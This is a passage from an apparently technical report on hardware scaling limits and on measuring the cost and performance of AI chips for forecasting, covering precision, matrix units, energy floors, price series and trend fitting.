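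Voltage stopped falling because transistors never switch off completely. Lowering the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, lets more current leak through while it is off. At best, the leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 millivolts. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) describes how power density rises as a result and the heat limits clock speeds. Moore warned a chip conference in 2003 that "No exponential is forever". According to *Is AI the over hyped bubble that is about to burst*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, the efficiency gains from shrinking had run out within a year of his warning, and clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz since.

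Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

Transistors have less room to shrink than they once did. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* expects them to stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers. The industry's own 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use, projects less shrinkage in the near future, with the spacing between transistor gates falling from 48 nanometers to just 38 by 2037. If spacing shrank by that much in both directions, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in a given area, compared with about 180 times as many if the number doubled every two years for 15 years. Stacking transistors in layers could make up some of the difference.

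### Graphics chips and matrix units

Once clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once. General-purpose processors were poorly suited to this because so much of their area goes to control circuits, which determine what the chip does next. Slides by the Stanford computer architect John Hennessy compare a core of Intel's Skylake processor with Google's second TPU. Control circuits take up 30 percent of the Skylake core and 2 percent of the TPU. Arithmetic takes up 21 percent of the Skylake core and 39 percent of the TPU, nearly twice the share. Increasing the arithmetic share further could yield at most another factor of 2.6, and less in practice because a chip also needs memory and connections.

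GPUs reduce the control needed per operation much as the Cray-1's vector instructions did, by applying one instruction to many numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, count 16,896 ordinary 32-bit cores in the larger versions of the H100. In each cycle, every core can do a multiplication and an addition, so together they can do about 33,800 operations.

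Most of the H100's 541,000 operations per cycle therefore come from its matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. The first ones, in 2017, multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third matrix to the result in one cycle. That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions on 48 input numbers, or 2.7 operations per number read, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary core, which reads three numbers to do two operations. Larger matrices raise the ratio further, because the same calculation on n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers.

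The H100's matrix units do 16 times as many operations per cycle with 16-bit numbers as its ordinary cores do with 32-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, which leaves a factor of about eight from the matrix units themselves.

Chip designers could still remove some overhead. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do per cycle. They assume that at least a third of the chip serves these operations, and estimate that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. So the part of the chip serving these operations has roughly ten times as many transistors as bare multipliers would need. Removing all of this overhead, which nobody expects, would give a one-time tenfold speedup in 16-bit arithmetic.

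### Gains that can happen only once

Lower precision is the clearest example of a gain that runs out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that common AI formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and that developers had captured most of the easy gains by 2025. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and halving the number of bits twice more would leave a single bit.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, shows how much these gains can inflate a trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace Nvidia's 2024 version, a thousandfold gain in eight years, to a comparison of two chips. The P100 of 2016 reached 19 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16 bits, and the B200 of 2024 reaches 20,000 × 10¹² at 4 bits if it can skip zeros. In this breakdown, the factor for matrix units is the H100's and the last row is the gain left over after the other factors, so both are rough.

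| Source | Factor | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | 2× | Little, unless networks tolerate many more zeros |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4× | At most 4×, at one bit |
| Matrix units | about 8× | Only by making them larger, which takes more transistors |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2× | Yes, but silicon and power use grow too |
| Everything else, mostly more transistors per piece | about 8× | As long as transistors keep shrinking |

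The last row amounts to a doubling every 2.7 years, while Huang's law implies a doubling every 0.8 years. Extending Huang's law for another decade means assuming, among other things, that each number can be represented with less than one bit.

Nvidia moved to two pieces of silicon because its chips had reached the largest area that lithography machines can pattern at once. It could add a third or fourth piece, and data centers can add more chips. Both methods can keep adding speed for as long as someone pays for the extra hardware, but they do little to make each operation cheaper.

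### What the trend in Nvidia's chips contains

Del Sozzo and colleagues avoid the worst of these problems by fitting a separate exponential trend at each precision. They used the peak figures for 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, excluding any gain from skipped zeros.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 |
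| 64-bit speed, chips with many 64-bit units | 40% | 2.05 |
| 64-bit speed, chips with few | 20% | 3.79 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 |
| Power rating | 5% | 15 |

Even the 16-bit trend contains two one-time gains. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds for those years, and the switch to 16-bit hardware adds a factor of two. Matrix units, introduced a year later, add a factor of eight. Growth of 62 percent a year over 18 years multiplies speed by about 6,100. Without the two gains, speed grows by a factor of about 380, which is 39 percent a year, or a doubling every 2.1 years.

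That is close to the 36 percent a year that Epoch AI found in earlier work, which covered more kinds of chip and analyzed matrix units separately. Epoch AI now estimates growth of about 1.6× a year since 2015, but matrix units and very low precision both arrived in that period. Over the next ten years, growth of 62 percent a year would make chips 127 times faster, while 39 percent would make them 27 times faster. The lower rate seems the safer default unless a forecaster can identify a future improvement comparable to matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that their measured rates will last, because so many of the improvements were short-term.

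### Why arithmetic units wait for memory

At the rates in the table, memory bandwidth grew about 39-fold in the 18 years in which 16-bit speed grew 6,100-fold. How much this matters depends on how many operations a program does on each byte it fetches:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

An H100 can fetch 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it needs about 295 16-bit operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Multiplying two n × n matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, which comes to n/3 operations per byte. Matrices about 900 numbers wide are therefore enough to reach the peak, and those in large language models are usually several thousand wide, so training easily meets this requirement.

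Generating text for a single user uses only a small fraction of the chip's arithmetic speed, because with 16-bit parameters the program does only one operation per byte read from memory. Using the chip's full speed takes about 300 users at once. A new chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would need about 600, and it would generate text no faster for a single user.

Memory had its own big jump in 2016, when Nvidia's data center GPUs adopted high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips and places them right beside the processor. The best bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second in one generation. But only so many connections fit along the processor's edges, as HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* explains. The startup d-Matrix puts the memory underneath the processor and claims about 20 times the bandwidth for a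 given area. However, each card has only 32 gigabytes, and HotHardware knew of no live demonstration. If the design works, it could produce another one-time jump in memory bandwidth, the resource that limits inference most.

Fetching data also uses a lot of energy. Ho and colleagues list about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to read one bit from a chip's external memory and about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation. Reading one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as more than 500 of these operations.

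### Physical limits on energy per operation

An H100 draws 700 watts, so at peak speed it uses about 0.7 picojoules for each 16-bit operation. Designers can remove only so much heat from a chip, so the lowest possible energy per operation eventually limits the chip's speed too.

Ho and colleagues estimate the minimum energy per operation by adding two parts. The first is the energy to switch a transistor, which they put at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, multiplied by the 30 to 3,000 transistors that must switch for a 4-bit operation. The second is the energy to charge the wires between transistors, which depends on the wires' length, their number and the square of the voltage. They draw values at random from the plausible ranges many thousands of times and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules each. They assume that energy rises with the square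 of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would take 3.4 femtojoules, making it about 207 times more efficient than on the H100. The uncertainty is large, and *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, a summary of the work by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, gives the remaining room for improvement as 50 to 1,000 times.

Newer sources seem much more pessimistic. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules per operation, which would leave room for only a sevenfold improvement on the H100's energy efficiency. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 100 to 5,000 femtojoules as the energy that logic alone now uses for a multiplication plus an addition, and treats 1 to 100 femtojoules as a target for devices beyond digital CMOS.

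The 100-femtojoule floor is hard to accept for AI chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the B300 in Nvidia's HGX servers a power rating of 1,100 watts and a 4-bit peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which works out at 79 femtojoules per operation, already below the floor. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* cites Ho and colleagues for the floor, but their limit is about 30 times lower at 16 bits and 500 times lower at 4. The floor is also of little use to a forecaster because it comes without a stated precision. By the estimate of Ho and colleagues, the B300's energy efficiency could improve about 140-fold at 16 bits and 370-fold at 4.

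How soon chips might reach the limit depends on how fast their efficiency improves. Epoch AI states that leading chips become about 40 percent more efficient each year, doubling every 2.7 years, but 40 percent a year means a doubling every 2.1 years. It also reports that the B200 does three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of four years earlier. That is a doubling every 2.5 years, which is closer to the slower rate. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years starting from the H100 in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate, a 207-fold gain (7.7 doublings), around 2043, and the 50-fold and 1,000-fold limits around 2037 and 2049. Progress would probably slow well before then, as the easier efficiency gains ran out.

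These limits apply only to digital chips that turn the energy of every switch into heat. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy any computer needs to erase a bit of information, is much lower, at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes ten erased bits per 8-bit operation and estimates a possible efficiency gain of about three million times over present chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle go further. Both would need technology that nobody yet manufactures at scale, so a forecast that relies on either should include an estimate of when it will arrive.

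Some forecasts already include the CMOS limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule multiplied by 1 percent of the energy that Earth gives off in a year. That efficiency is Ho and colleagues' figure for 4-bit operations, but *GATE* omits the precision. At 16 bits, the cap would be 16 times lower. The mistake hardly matters for the next few decades, because the cap is billions of times what a million H100s could do in a year.

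## Measuring what a calculation costs

Forecasters need hardware prices as well as speeds to predict how much computing a budget will buy. They divide one by the other, but analysts disagree about which price and speed to use. For example, the price can be for a complete machine or a bare chip, and the speed can be measured at 64-bit or 4-bit precision.

In 1977 a Cray-1 cost $7.9 million, or $42 million in 2025 dollars, and its peak speed was 160 million FLOP/s. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at $26,000, and Nvidia lists the chip's peak 64-bit speed as 34 trillion FLOP/s.

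Cray-1: $42,000,000 / (1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s) = $0.26 per FLOP/s
H100: $26,000 / (3.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) = $0.00000000076 per FLOP/s

The price fell by a factor of 343 million in 48 years. That is 28.4 halvings, or one every 20 months. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the calculation | Fall in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 343 million-fold | 20.3 months |
| H100 price includes the rest of the system | 255 million-fold | 20.6 months |
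| Cray-1 sold for $5 million, the bottom of its price range | 217 million-fold | 20.8 months |
| Yearly cost replaces purchase price, and the H100 loses value faster | 172 million-fold | 21.1 months |
| No adjustment for inflation | 65 million-fold | 22.2 months |
| H100 does 64-bit arithmetic on its matrix units | 676 million-fold | 19.6 months |
| H100 does 16-bit arithmetic on its matrix units | 10 billion-fold | 17.3 months |

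Precision matters most by far. The other choices hardly affect the halving time, because an error of a factor of two or even five makes little difference over 48 years. Most of the series that AI forecasters use cover only 3 to 15 years, so the same errors distort their trends much more. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, a factor-of-two error at one end of a 2.75-year series makes the doubling time look like either one year or four and a half.

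### Whole systems and bare chips

The example compares a Cray-1 that is complete except for about $1 million of disks with a chip that needs a server, a network and a power supply to work. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* reports that xAI spent around $7 billion on Colossus, which has over 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. The table's second row uses the resulting figure of about $35,000 per GPU.

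The rest of a system can cost far more than its processor. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, describes a Dell desktop computer that cost $809 in late 2005, of which the Intel processor accounted for $218. The other $591 paid for disk drives, software, assembly and other items, which had not become cheaper as quickly as processors had. Nordhaus estimates that if computation made up the whole price of a computer in 1965 but only a quarter of it in 2005, counting only that quarter would raise the yearly fall in price from 45 to 48 percent. A price series for whole computers therefore understates progress in chips. If the other parts get cheaper more slowly, a series based on chip prices alone will overstate how much computing a data center budget can buy.

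Publicly funded supercomputers have some of the best records of whole-system prices. The Next Platform compared several of these machines, using peak 64-bit speeds and costs in 2023 dollars. The last column gives each machine's cost divided by its peak speed.

| Year | Machine | Cost, millions | Cost per trillion FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Cray-1A | $36.8 | $230 billion |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | $72 | $50 million |
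| 2008 | Roadrunner | $140 | $101,000 |
| 2023 | Aurora | $200 | $100 |
| 2028 | Discovery (planned) | $4,000 | $590 |

The article gives 6.25 million as the number of Cray-1As needed to reach one trillion FLOP/s, but the correct number is 10¹² / (1.6 × 10⁸), or 6,250. The article's total cost of $230 billion is correct, since it equals 6,250 machines at $36.8 million each.

The Discovery row is much less reliable than the others because The Next Platform guessed both the price and the number of chips. It also mentions having read that the machine might cost only $500 million. At that price, a trillion FLOP/s would cost $74, so the price of a trillion FLOP/s may have either risen since Aurora or fallen modestly.

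Supercomputers usually cost more per calculation than ordinary computers. Nordhaus calculated that IBM's Blue Horizon, with a list price of $50 million in 2002, cost 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Some of that gap comes from the two years between them. Nordhaus's price trend for the period implies that prices fell by a factor of 3.4 in two years, so the gap between machines of the same year would have been closer to tenfold.

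### List prices and prices paid

Aurora's price of $100 per trillion FLOP/s is low partly because Intel delivered the machine years late and wrote off $300 million of the $500 million contract. At the full contract price, the figure would be $250. That is still less than the price of a bare H100 at 64 bits, which is $765 per trillion FLOP/s, or $388 using the matrix units.

Launch prices are the most consistent records for ordinary chips, and Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses them. They are easy to look up, but they miss later discounts and shortages, and many data center chips never had a public list price. AI Impacts (2017), a research project on the future of AI, could not find release prices for many machines and left out processors without them. It cleaned its data by looking for mistakes when a calculation gave an unbelievable result, and warned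 that this process tends to leave in errors that produce believable results.

Epoch AI instead estimates what buyers actually paid around when each chip began shipping in volume, using reported transactions, executives' statements and order values. When it has only a range, it takes the geometric mean. It uses one price for most chips in all years, but lowers the H100's from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025.

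Google and Amazon design their own chips and until recently did not sell them, so those chips have no market price. Epoch AI instead uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which leaves out the large margin that Nvidia's customers pay. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 in late 2025, compared with 4.4 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. This is a fair measure of how much computing Google gets for its money, but it is misleading for an outside buyer, because Google could charge two and a half times its cost for a v6e before the GB300 offered more performance per dollar on paper.

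### Buying and renting

A purchase price buys a machine that will run for years, whereas a forecaster often wants the cost of a calculation. Nordhaus converts one to the other with a standard formula from economics:

hourly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) / hours of use per year

Nordhaus assumes a real interest rate of 10 percent, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and adds operating costs. On these assumptions, an H100 would cost $2.60 an hour before electricity. The assumptions suit an office computer better than an AI chip. If the H100 ran all 8,766 hours of the year, it would cost 59 cents an hour. If it also lost 30 percent of its value each year because better chips kept replacing it, the cost would rise to $1.19 an hour.

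These assumptions don't affect a trend if they are the same for every machine, because they cancel out. They don't cancel if newer machines depreciate faster or run for more of the day. The table's fourth row assumes depreciation of 10 percent for the Cray-1 and 30 percent for the H100, which halves the measured progress.

Electricity has also become a bigger part of the cost. A Cray-1 drew 115 kilowatts, so running one all year at an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $100,000, little more than 1 percent of its yearly capital cost under Nordhaus's assumptions. An H100 would use about $600 of electricity a year, or 12 percent of its yearly capital cost. Including electricity reduces the total fall in the cost of 64-bit computing from 343 million-fold to about 310 million-fold.

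The hourly prices that cloud companies publish are an imperfect way around these assumptions, because they include the companies' profit, which changes with competition. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) tracked the price of two popular types of Amazon cloud server in the United Kingdom, adjusted for inflation and for the speed of the hardware. The price fell fastest around late 2013, when a new competitor entered the market, and nothing in particular had happened to chips that year. It fell more slowly after the mid-2010s.

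AI Impacts left cloud prices out of its trend because in 2015 renting appeared to cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of getting the same computing. Part of that gap probably came from comparing rented general-purpose processors with purchased GPUs. The price of the Amazon server it checked fell by almost half, from $1.17 an hour in April 2015 to $0.62 in October 2017. That was considerably faster than the improvement AI Impacts found in GPUs over the same period.

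### Adjusting for inflation

US consumer prices rose by a factor of about 5.3 between 1977 and 2025, so ignoring inflation over that period understates the fall in the cost of computing by the same factor. Inflation matters less over short periods. Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025 grows 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in unadjusted dollars.

Analysts also choose different price indexes. Nordhaus uses the index for gross domestic product, which covers everything an economy produces, as do Coyle and Hampton. Epoch AI and Our World in Data use consumer prices. In a note on adjusting AI investment, Our World in Data explains that no index exists for AI-related goods and services, and that consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought. An index of chip prices would not work, because dividing by it would remove the trend the forecaster is trying to measure.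 Nordhaus points out that even general indexes have this problem to a small degree, since they include computers.

The price of computing can also be measured against wages. Nordhaus found that between 1850 and 2006 it fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion relative to other goods and 73 trillion relative to labor. The tenfold difference reflects the rise in real wages over that period. The labor figure is the right one for forecasting when a computer will do a job more cheaply than a person, and the goods figure for forecasting what a fixed budget will buy.

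### Best buys, typical chips and what people bought

Epoch AI calculated an older and widely cited trend from 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It merged two existing datasets, removed duplicates and dropped everything before 2006, because it could not check the speeds of those chips and they could not easily do general-purpose calculations. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. Fitting the same data in different ways gave different answers:

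| GPUs included | Number | Doubling time | 95 percent range | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24–2.72 | 17× |
| Those common in AI research | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54–3.13 | 28× |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54–3.52 | 10× |

For this trend, Epoch AI chose the last group, the "top" GPUs, for having the most FLOP/s per dollar rather than the highest speed. Their doubling time is significantly longer than that of GPUs as a whole. The AI group's apparently faster trend could be due to chance, or laboratories may have become pickier, since the older GPUs in the group were middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best. That would make the group's trend faster without any extra progress in hardware. Epoch AI concluded that the most reliable figure for the doubling time was about 2.5 years.

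AI Impacts also looked at the GPUs with the most performance per dollar. It used old copies of a web page where Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark results, listed the top 50. The highest entries fluctuated and sometimes disappeared, which should not happen if they reflect real improvements in hardware, so AI Impacts used the GPU at the 95th percentile instead. Performance per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years up to early 2017.

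Each of these methods gives a chip that sold a million units the same weight as one that hardly anybody bought. Epoch AI's newer series weights chips by spending instead. For each quarter Q it calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where i runs over 24 kinds of AI chip and TPP is total processing performance, the bit-weighted measure from US export controls. The result was 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. A fitted trend through the 12 quarters grows 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 36 to 66 percent.

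The series moves when buyers change chips, not when a better chip is announced. From 2023 to mid-2024, most spending went to the H100, and performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to the GB200 and GB300. Throughout this second period, other chips offered much better value on paper. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the average performance per dollar but accounted for less than 3 percent of spending.

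Google's and Amazon's chips account for a small share of spending, so their low prices hardly affect the trend. Fitting the published quarterly figures for only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 gives growth of about 48 percent a year. Google's and Amazon's prices could matter more if their chips take a larger share.

### Precision

The University of Tübingen's *H100* gives the chip's 16-bit peak as about 989 trillion FLOP/s when it skips no zeros. Dividing $26,000 by that peak gives the cost per FLOP/s behind the 10 billion-fold fall in the first table. The extra factor of 29 over the 64-bit result comes from smaller numbers and matrix units, neither of which the Cray-1 had. The full fall applies to training neural networks, but not to weather forecasting that needs 64-bit results.

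AI Impacts found that GPUs' 64-bit performance per dollar did not improve over the five years to 2017 and eventually got markedly worse, as many chips were up to 32 times slower at 64-bit calculations than at 32-bit ones. AI Impacts ignored that trend, reasoning that manufacturers were deliberately giving up 64-bit speed.

Epoch AI cites a 2019 estimate by Asya Bergal that gives doubling times of 4.4 years at 32 bits, 3.0 years at 16 bits and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition. Epoch AI distrusts the last figure because it rests on nine data points. In its own data, the 16-bit doubling time was about 2.3 years, not clearly different from the 32-bit one, but only 91 of the 470 GPUs had both a price and a 16-bit speed.

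Bit-weighting reduces the problem in the new spending series but does not remove it. Epoch AI puts the GB300's performance at roughly 200 times that of the P100 of 2016. The P100 scores about 300 on the bit-weighted scale, so Epoch AI must be using the GB300's 4-bit score of 60,000 rather than its 8-bit score of 40,000. With the 8-bit score, the GB300 would deliver 1.55 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, less than the 1.76 times for the older GB200. Growth in the whole series would drop from 49 to about 40 percent a year, and the doubling time would rise to two years. The slower rate is a better planning assumption for developers who cannot use 4-bit arithmetic.

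### Why MIPS undersells the Cray-1

Prices per MIPS can make very different machines look like equally good value. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compiled prices and speeds for about 150 machines, starting with calculation by hand. Prices here are in thousands of 1997 dollars:

| Machine | Year | Price | MIPS | MIPS per thousand dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
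| Cray-1 | 1976 | 24,500 | 150 | 0.0061 |
| Apple II | 1977 | 3.02 | 0.02 | 0.0066 |
| Commodore PET | 1977 | 3.48 | 0.06 | 0.0172 |
| VAX 11/780 | 1977 | 464 | 1 | 0.0022 |
| Gateway G6-200 | 1997 | 2.95 | 350 | 119 |

By this measure, the Cray-1, then the world's fastest computer, was no better value than an Apple II, and a Commodore PET was nearly three times as good. A slightly lower price would put the Cray-1 ahead of the Apple II. Moravec used $10 million, but at $7.9 million the Cray-1 would score 0.0077.

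The more serious problem is that a count of instructions credits a vector instruction with only one of its 64 additions. Moravec's ratings are not a strict count, which could not exceed 80 MIPS for the Cray-1. Nordhaus gives the formula that Moravec devised for comparing machines:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates how much information an instruction handles, and the denominator is the average time per operation when a program does seven additions for every multiplication. The numerator is only 28 higher for a 64-bit machine than for an 8-bit one. But the Apple II's 8-bit processor had no floating-point circuits and could not multiply in one instruction, so it needed a long routine to multiply two floating-point numbers.

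Per 1997 dollar, the Cray-1 offered a peak of 6.5 floating-point operations a second and the Apple II offered 6.6 of Moravec's instructions a second. If the Apple II needed 100 instructions for each floating-point operation, the Cray-1 was about 100 times better value for scientific work. It was probably much worse value for word processing, because a typist could not have kept the Cray-1's vector circuits busy. MIPS per dollar is a reasonable guide for general-purpose computing, but a worse one for training neural networks, which is much more like the work the Cray-1 was built for.

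### The long series

Nordhaus needed a measure that could cover both clerks with pencils and modern computers. In his 2007 study of 253 devices, he set the speed of manual calculation to 1, which roughly means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiplying them in 80. He measured early machines by how fast they could add, later ones by MIPS and formulas like Moravec's, and recent ones by benchmarks that run real programs, linking each measure to the next.

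Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked its final figure with a direct test. A Dell computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Moravec's formula converts those times to a speed 470 billion times that of manual calculation. The chained index gave 410 billion, which is close for a chain with so many links.

Short stretches of the chain are less dependable. Nordhaus looked at 30 computers that had results on both SYSmark98 and WorldBench, two office benchmarks, between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar rose 38 percent a year on one benchmark and 24 percent on the other, and the benchmarks' publishers could not explain the difference.

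The long series agree more closely than independent series would, because they share data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several and found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s. Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), the first version of his study, had put the growth in computer power at a similar rate, 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001. Much of its data came from Moravec, as did much of the data in a 2014 series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years using a separate collection by John McCallum, which Nordhaus's 2007 revision also relied on for performance figures up to 2003.

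Sandberg and Bostrom's results also depend heavily on the unit. A tenfold improvement took 5.6 years measured in MIPS and 7.7 years measured in FLOP/s on Linpack. Over 50 years, the MIPS trend implies about 270 times as much improvement as the FLOP/s trend.

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 with benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, which time real programs on general-purpose processors. These benchmarks have "speed" scores for finishing one task and "rate" scores for how many tasks a machine gets through. Processors with many cores do much better on rate. Between 2015 and 2022, performance per dollar on integer tasks rose about 12 percent a year by rate and 6 percent by speed. On floating-point tasks, the cost of a given speed went up. Coyle and Hampton also combined these processors with Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, but nobody knew how much computing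 people did on each, so their estimates of the yearly rise in performance per dollar from 2015 to 2022 range from 4 to 21 percent, depending on the assumed share of GPUs.

The study's published rates are base-10 logarithms written as percentages. A GPU figure of 8.1 percent a year therefore means growth by a factor of 10^0.081, or 21 percent, and a doubling time of 3.7 years. A reader who took it for an ordinary percentage would calculate a doubling time of more than eight years. Nordhaus's rates are natural logarithms, also written as percentages, so a fall of 50.7 percent a year means that the price halves every 1.4 years.

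With all the rates converted, the main series look like this:

| Series | What it covers | Measure of performance | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1969–2005 | Chained benchmarks | 1.4 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, 1940s–2000s | MIPS | 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Computers, 1940s–2000s | Linpack FLOP/s | 2.3 years |
| AI Impacts | Best-value GPUs, to early 2017 | Passmark scores | 3.7 years |
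| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 2.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | General-purpose processors, 2015–2022 | Average of four benchmarks | 21 years |
| Epoch AI | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Bit-weighted peak | 1.7 years |

The two figures of 1.7 years match only by coincidence. One describes whole computers running ordinary instructions over about six decades, and the other describes AI chips alone over three years, with Nvidia's newest chip rated at 4-bit precision. The last row is the most relevant to the cost of AI hardware in the next few years, but it covers less than two doublings.

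## Fitting a trend and extending it

A quantity that grows by a steady percentage becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so analysts usually fit price-performance with

ln(performance per dollar) = a + g × years

A least-squares fit gives the a and g that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. On a logarithmic scale, a miss by a factor of two counts the same in 1980 as in 2025. Without logarithms, the newest hardware would determine nearly the whole fit, because its numbers are so much larger.

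Epoch AI's spending-weighted series for AI chips has only 12 points, few enough to fit by hand. These values come from its published spending and performance per dollar for each chip, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

If t is the number of quarters since the start, t̄ its average and y the value in the table, then

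g = Σ(t − t̄) ln y / Σ(t − t̄)² = 14.27 / 143 = 0.0998 per quarter

That is 0.399 a year, and e^0.399 is 1.49, which is Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year.

### What the confidence interval covers

The standard formula for a slope's uncertainty gives a 90 percent range of 36 to 64 percent growth a year for this series. Epoch AI got 36 to 66 percent by bootstrapping, or refitting the line many times to random resamples of the data. Both methods assume that the true growth rate never changed and that each point scatters around the line independently of its neighbors.

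The same line fitted at the end of 2024, using the eight quarters then available, would have had a slope of 19 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 8 to 31 percent. One year later, the same method gave 49 percent, which was outside that range because buyers had switched to a new generation of chips. The first seven quarters contained no sign of how large that switch would be.

The interval also does not reflect uncertainty about which measure to use. AI Impacts reports bootstrap ranges for Sandberg and Bostrom's two price series. A tenfold gain in computing per dollar took 5.3 to 5.9 years measured in MIPS and 6.5 to 9.2 years measured in FLOP/s. The ranges do not overlap, although the two series cover roughly the same decades.

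In its study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI called a doubling time below two years or above three implausible given the data. That range described past growth, and a forecast that extended it would have missed the 1.7 years that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, though part of the difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

### Choosing the period

In 2017 AI Impacts compared two growth rates for computing per dollar. Over the previous quarter century, it had grown tenfold about every 4 years. Between 2011 and 2017, the best-value hardware improved at a rate that would take 10 to 16 years to produce a tenfold gain. Over ten years, the long-run rate would give a 316-fold increase (10^(10/4)), while the recent rate, taken as tenfold every 13 years, would give about a 6-fold increase (10^(10/13)).

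AI Impacts saw no sign of slowing in the recent data, and noted that the longer trends used somewhat different measures, which might explain the difference in rates. A forecaster in 2017 could have argued for either rate. The long-term trend covered a more than millionfold gain and the recent trend only about a threefold gain, but the recent trend was for GPUs, which were by then the cheapest source of computing.

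Fitting a trend to the most recent period is not always safer. Nordhaus's 2001 series, as AI Impacts summarizes it, grew by less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by around 80 percent a year after 1980. Extending the slower rate from 1980 would have given at most a 14-fold gain in ten years, while growth of 80 percent a year gives a 357-fold gain.

### From the P100 to the GB300

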